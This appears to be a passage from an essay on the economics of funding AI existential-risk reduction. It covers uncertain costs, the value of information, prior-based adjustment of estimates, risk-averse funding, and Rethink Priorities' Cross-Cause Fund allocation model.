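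Larger figures elsewhere can mislead if they leave out how well the spending works. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even using the very low probabilities associated with the AI researcher Yann LeCun. But this assumes the payment removes the danger for certain. The 10% is therefore the value of complete safety, and it doesn't help much in deciding how much to spend on research that might remove a small part of the risk.

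The value of a life is also open to dispute. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares Jones's figures with US spending on asteroid deflection. Chevalier estimates that spending about $3 billion lowered the ten-year risk to the American population by 1.2 in 100,000, which implies a value of about $0.75 million per life. Jones uses $7.5 million for a life ten years from now. Chevalier suggests that the public may struggle to judge such small probabilities, and that each country may rely on others to spend the money. If so, her figure is more useful for predicting government spending than for deciding how much governments should spend.

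### When the cost is uncertain

Jones's planner knows what the spending will cost. Suppose instead that one unit of some result, such as averting a microdoom, costs either $1 million or $9 million, with equal probability. A million dollars then buys either 1 or 0.11 units, an average of 0.56. But dividing $1 million by the average cost of $5 million per unit gives only 0.2 units.

Which figure is right depends on how the funder spends the money. Suppose a funder has $90 million for a project that delivers one unit and can be repeated, always at the same unknown cost of either $1 million or $9 million. The money buys either 90 units or 10, an average of 50, which is 0.56 per million dollars. If the funder instead pays for many different one-unit projects, whose costs turn out to be $1 million or $9 million independently of each other, the $90 million buys about 18 units, or 0.2 per million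 dollars. A funder who commits to completing a single project, whatever it costs, spends an average of $5 million for one unit, which is also 0.2 per million dollars.

*Probability distributions of Cost-Effectiveness can be misleading* originally recommended dividing by the mean cost as a general rule. The revised post withdraws that recommendation because commenters pointed out that donors usually give a fixed amount. Its example is a project that saves one life and is equally likely to cost $10, $1,000 or $1,990. If a donor with $6,000 can repeat the project at the same cost each time, the money saves about 203 lives on average, and the $10 case accounts for nearly all of that average. If the donor instead funds six different projects, two at each cost, the $6,000 saves six lives.

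The larger number is right only if the project can be repeated 600 times without losing effect. That is seldom possible in AI safety, because doing the same research twice adds little. One commenter saw the same flaw in an example where a tiny chance of zero cost made the average result per dollar infinite, even though a funder could carry out the project only a limited number of times.

Averaging results per dollar can make a harmful project look good. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a project costs $100 million and raises the risk by one microdoom, and a 10% chance that it costs $1 million and lowers the risk by one microdoom. The average is a reduction of 0.09 microdooms per million dollars. But anyone who commits to paying for the whole project raises the risk by 0.8 microdooms in expectation.

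Health economists face the same choice when they compare treatments. *Estimating CE Ratios under Second-order Uncertainty* (Stinnett and Paltiel, 1997) argues for dividing the mean cost by the mean effect. It shows that this method follows from the theory behind cost-effectiveness analysis, while averaging the ratio of cost to effect is internally inconsistent and can lead to inefficient choices. The argument suits a funder who adopts whole projects and pays what they turn out to cost.

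Most AI safety grants are simpler, because the funder sets the amount in advance. The right figure is then the expected reduction divided by the size of the grant, which is 1.89 microdooms per million dollars for the illustrative programme. The choice of method matters more for large efforts such as political campaigns, whose final cost can be uncertain by orders of magnitude.

A health economist commenting on the post also recommended cost-effectiveness acceptability curves, which plot a project's probability of meeting each possible standard of value for money. The illustrative programme has a 17% chance of meeting a standard of one microdoom per million dollars, although its mean is almost twice that standard. The curve doesn't show which project is better on average. A project with a 5% chance of success has a 5% chance of meeting the standard whether success would be worth ten or a million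 times the standard.

### Paying to find out more

A funder who can wait can also learn more before choosing. Suppose a safety measure costs 5 and halves the risk of losing 100. There is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 41%, so the mean risk is 9%. The measure prevents an expected loss of 4.5, less than its cost, so it is not worth buying.

If the funder could learn the true risk first, the measure would be worth buying when the risk is 41%. It would prevent an expected loss of 20.5, for a net gain of 15.5. The funder has a 20% chance of learning that the risk is 41%, so the information is worth 0.2 × 15.5, or 3.1. The same calculation would give the value of finding out whether we live in one of Bates's low-risk or high-risk worlds.

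Information has value only if it could change the decision. If the measure cost 0.4, the funder would buy it at either level of risk, and if it cost 25, the funder would never buy it. In both cases learning the true risk would be worth nothing, even though the risk is just as uncertain as before.

Imperfect information is worth less. A study that gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever risk is the true one, would be worth about 1.8. Delay also lowers the value. If a perfect study takes so long that the measure can then remove only a quarter of the risk, the information is worth 1.05.

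The same calculation applies to the choice between the illustrative programme and the pandemic project. Learning the programme's exact effect beforehand would let the funder switch to the pandemic project whenever the programme would avert fewer than 10 microdooms. This would raise the expected reduction from 18.9 to 25.9 microdooms, a gain of 7. Learning only one of the three factors exactly would raise it by 3.6 microdooms instead. At the pandemic project's price of $1 million per microdoom, the funder should be willing to pay up to $3.6 million to learn one factor, which is more than a third of the programme's cost.

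The alternative also determines which factor is worth studying. If the funder were choosing between two alignment projects instead, the probability of an AI catastrophe would multiply the effects of both, so learning it would show how much good each project does but not which is better. That funder should study what share of the avoidable risk each project would remove. A funder deciding between AI safety and malaria nets has much more reason to study the probability of catastrophe.

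Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, has a similar result for a regulator who limits how an AI company divides its computing power among customers, capabilities research and safety research. Extra computing power for safety research has to come from one of the other two uses. In Gan's model, the test for which source would be the smaller sacrifice is the same whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%. The regulator can therefore choose the source without settling how dangerous AI is, though the danger would surely affect how much to sacrifice for safety.

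Gan also examines how much a regulator loses by committing to fixed shares before knowing how well safety research works. Among the rules and technologies tested, the loss is small unless safety research also speeds up capabilities. Learning first is then more valuable, because faster capabilities change the downsides of each rule. The probabilities come from an assumed scenario, but the result suggests that even very large uncertainty may matter little to a particular choice.

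### Adjusting a rough estimate

So far the funder has taken the estimates at face value. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by its co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that a funder should first adjust a rough estimate by combining it with a prior, which is what the funder would have expected before seeing the estimate.

Karnofsky's example is a website that ranks beers. The site scores every beer as if it had ten extra reviews at the average score of 3.66 out of 5, to stop a few enthusiastic reviews from putting a beer at the top. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, and one with a hundred scores 4.88.

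For charities, Karnofsky recommends weighting the prior and the estimate by their precision. If both follow bell curves, the adjusted mean is the average of the two means, each weighted by one divided by its variance. For quantities that vary by orders of magnitude, the same rule applies to their logarithms. Suppose an estimate is 100 times the median of the prior:

| Spread of the estimate's error, on a log scale | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted median, as a multiple of the prior median |
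|---|---|---|
| Half the prior's spread | 80% | 40 |
| Equal to the prior's spread | 50% | 10 |
| Double the prior's spread | 20% | 2.5 |

The mean can fall much further than the median. Suppose the funder's prior for a $10 million safety programme has a median of 0.01 microdooms and the same relative spread as the illustrative programme's product. The estimate of one microdoom is then 100 times the prior median, and the adjusted median is 0.1 microdooms. The adjusted distribution is also narrower, so its mean is only about 4 times its median. The expected effect falls from 18.9 microdooms to 0.43. The prior mean was 0.19, so an estimate 100 times the prior median only slightly more than doubles the expected effect.

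This adjustment is right only if the estimator's ranges describe the error in a calculation that leaves out how effective such programmes usually are. If the estimator chose the ranges after considering everything they knew, including how often ambitious projects fail, the ranges already reflect the prior, and applying it again would count the same evidence twice.

The prior is also hard to choose. Karnofsky asks whether a deworming charity should be compared with the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and notes that nobody has the figures. If the prior and the estimate are equally uncertain, raising the prior median tenfold raises the adjusted median about threefold, which is enough to reverse many funding decisions.

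Some adjustment is still essential when a funder picks the highest of many estimates, because that estimate probably ranks first partly because of error. Suppose 100 projects have true effects with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the errors in the estimates are just as large. The highest estimate will typically be about 3,500 times the median project's effect, but that project's true effect will typically be only about 60 times the median. A funder who compares the unadjusted highest estimate with a well-measured alternative will be disappointed more often than not.

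Karnofsky also uses the adjustment against claims of extravagant benefits. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a benefit of *X* with a standard error of *X*. The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1), so a claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 only about 0.001. Larger claims then deserve less attention. But this result depends on using normal distributions, with an error that grows in proportion to the claim. If the prior and the error are instead normal on a log scale, with equal spreads, a claim of 100 times the prior median shrinks to 10 times and a claim of a million times shrinks to 1,000 times, so larger claims still count for more. To dismiss astronomical estimates, a funder needs a reason to think that their relative error grows with their size, or a prior with a thinner upper tail.

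### Funders who dislike risk

Even with a well-adjusted distribution, a funder might not want to maximise the mean. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities examined this in a 2023 report comparing twelve hypothetical ways of spending $100 million on reducing existential risk with donations to other causes. She counted only people alive over roughly the next 120 to 180 years, to see whether the case for existential risk work holds without assumptions about the distant future.

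The table shows four of the scenarios. For comparison, malaria nets avert about 19 DALYs per $1,000.

| Scenario | Chance of lowering the risk | Chance of raising it | Mean reduction per $10 million (microdooms) | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 9% | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 49.5% | 40.5% | 1.5 | 200 |
| 7 | 81% | 9% | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 11% | 9% | 6.9 | 806 |

Duffy found that a project needed to average about 1.5 microdooms per $10 million to be ten times as cost-effective as malaria nets. The illustrative programme would fall short of that level if a funder used its median of 1, but would easily exceed it if the funder used its mean of 18.9. That mean is also well above the means of all the scenarios she considered plausible or possible, but below those of the three she called implausible, which range from 55 to 567.

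A risk-neutral funder, who cares only about the mean, should be almost indifferent between scenarios 4 and 5, and between 7 and 9. But some funders especially dislike the risk that their money will achieve nothing or do harm. Duffy found that even slight aversion to this risk makes scenarios 5 and 9 worse than doing nothing, because any effect they have is about 45% likely to be harmful. Scenarios 4 and 7 remain worthwhile with small to moderate aversion, although even slight aversion brings the value of most projects like them to within ten times that of malaria nets.

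This kind of aversion penalises a project that lowers the probability of catastrophe but may well not change the outcome. Duffy also tried a milder rule that gives credit for changing the probability itself. Under this rule, projects that are likely to have an effect, and likely to help if they do, keep a high value at both levels of aversion she tested.

The milder rule is easier to defend. Suppose 1,000 funders could each pay for a separate programme that lowers the probability of catastrophe by 18.9 microdooms. Each of them would almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens. If all of them refused for that reason, the probability of catastrophe would be almost two percentage points higher than if they had all paid, and the only benefit would be that they avoided feeling they had wasted money. A real chance of harm is a better reason for caution, but the mean already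 includes that chance, so a risk-averse funder is choosing to give it extra weight.

Someone who is averse to terrible outcomes, rather than to making no difference, has a reason to spend more on preventing catastrophe than the mean suggests. Lashkari's *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* (2025), a response to Jones's paper, raises the possibility of choosing whatever works best under the least favourable probabilities that seem credible. The recommendation then depends on which factor is uncertain. Suppose Jones's planner counts the full cost and thinks the risk could be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The planner would spend 8.3% of GDP a year using the mean of 5%, and 15.8% using the worst case of 10%. But if the planner also thinks that spending may not remove any of the risk, that becomes the worst case, and the same rule recommends spending nothing.

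### The Cross-Cause Fund

Rethink Priorities had to settle many of these questions at once when it launched its Cross-Cause Fund in 2026. The fund divides donations among charitable funds that work on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its model starts with thousands to millions of simulated results for each recipient and calculates how cost-effective the recipient is in six future periods under eight attitudes to risk. The attitudes range from using the plain mean to discounting optimistic outcomes or giving extra weight to avoiding harm.

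The model then scores each recipient under 14 worldviews. A worldview is a set of moral and factual assumptions, including how much to value animals and how much weight to give effects in each period. Rethink Priorities sensibly separates attitudes to risk from distrust of extreme simulated results, which it handles with the sceptical profiles described earlier. Someone may doubt that a one-in-a-thousand success would be as valuable as the simulation suggests, yet be willing to take a one-in-a-thousand chance. A single discount for both would hide which one led to a project's rejection.

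Worldviews can also include discounts for effects that may fade or whose direction is too hard to predict. Another multiplier accounts for the possibility that AI will make a recipient's work more or less effective. The model handles the risk of extinction separately.

The model gives each worldview a weight and uses six methods to turn the worldviews' scores into a division of the budget. One method, maximising expected choiceworthiness, chooses the option with the highest average score across worldviews. Another, Nash bargaining, looks for a compromise acceptable under every worldview. Rethink Priorities is unsure which method is best, so it also takes a weighted average of the six allocations. The model allocates an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, and lowers its estimate of each recipient's cost-effectiveness as that recipient receives more.

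Splitting the money can therefore make sense for two reasons. A large donor may exhaust a recipient's best opportunities, and should then fund the next one even if they care only about the mean. A small donor rarely will, so they need another reason to split, such as wanting their giving to reflect several moral views.

The allocation still depends on judgements that the simulations cannot settle. A reader asked whether counting effects more than 500 years away would dominate the results. Rethink Priorities confirmed that giving those effects any weight meaningfully above zero produces very large scores for projects to reduce existential risk, but said that some of its 14 worldviews give them no weight. The share of funding that goes to such projects therefore depends partly on how much those worldviews influence the allocation.

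The model also doesn't distinguish between a project that becomes less likely to succeed as funding grows and one that becomes more likely to backfire. It assumes only that extra money becomes less effective overall. Two such projects could have the same mean at every level of funding, but according to Duffy's results, even a slightly risk-averse donor might support one and reject the other.
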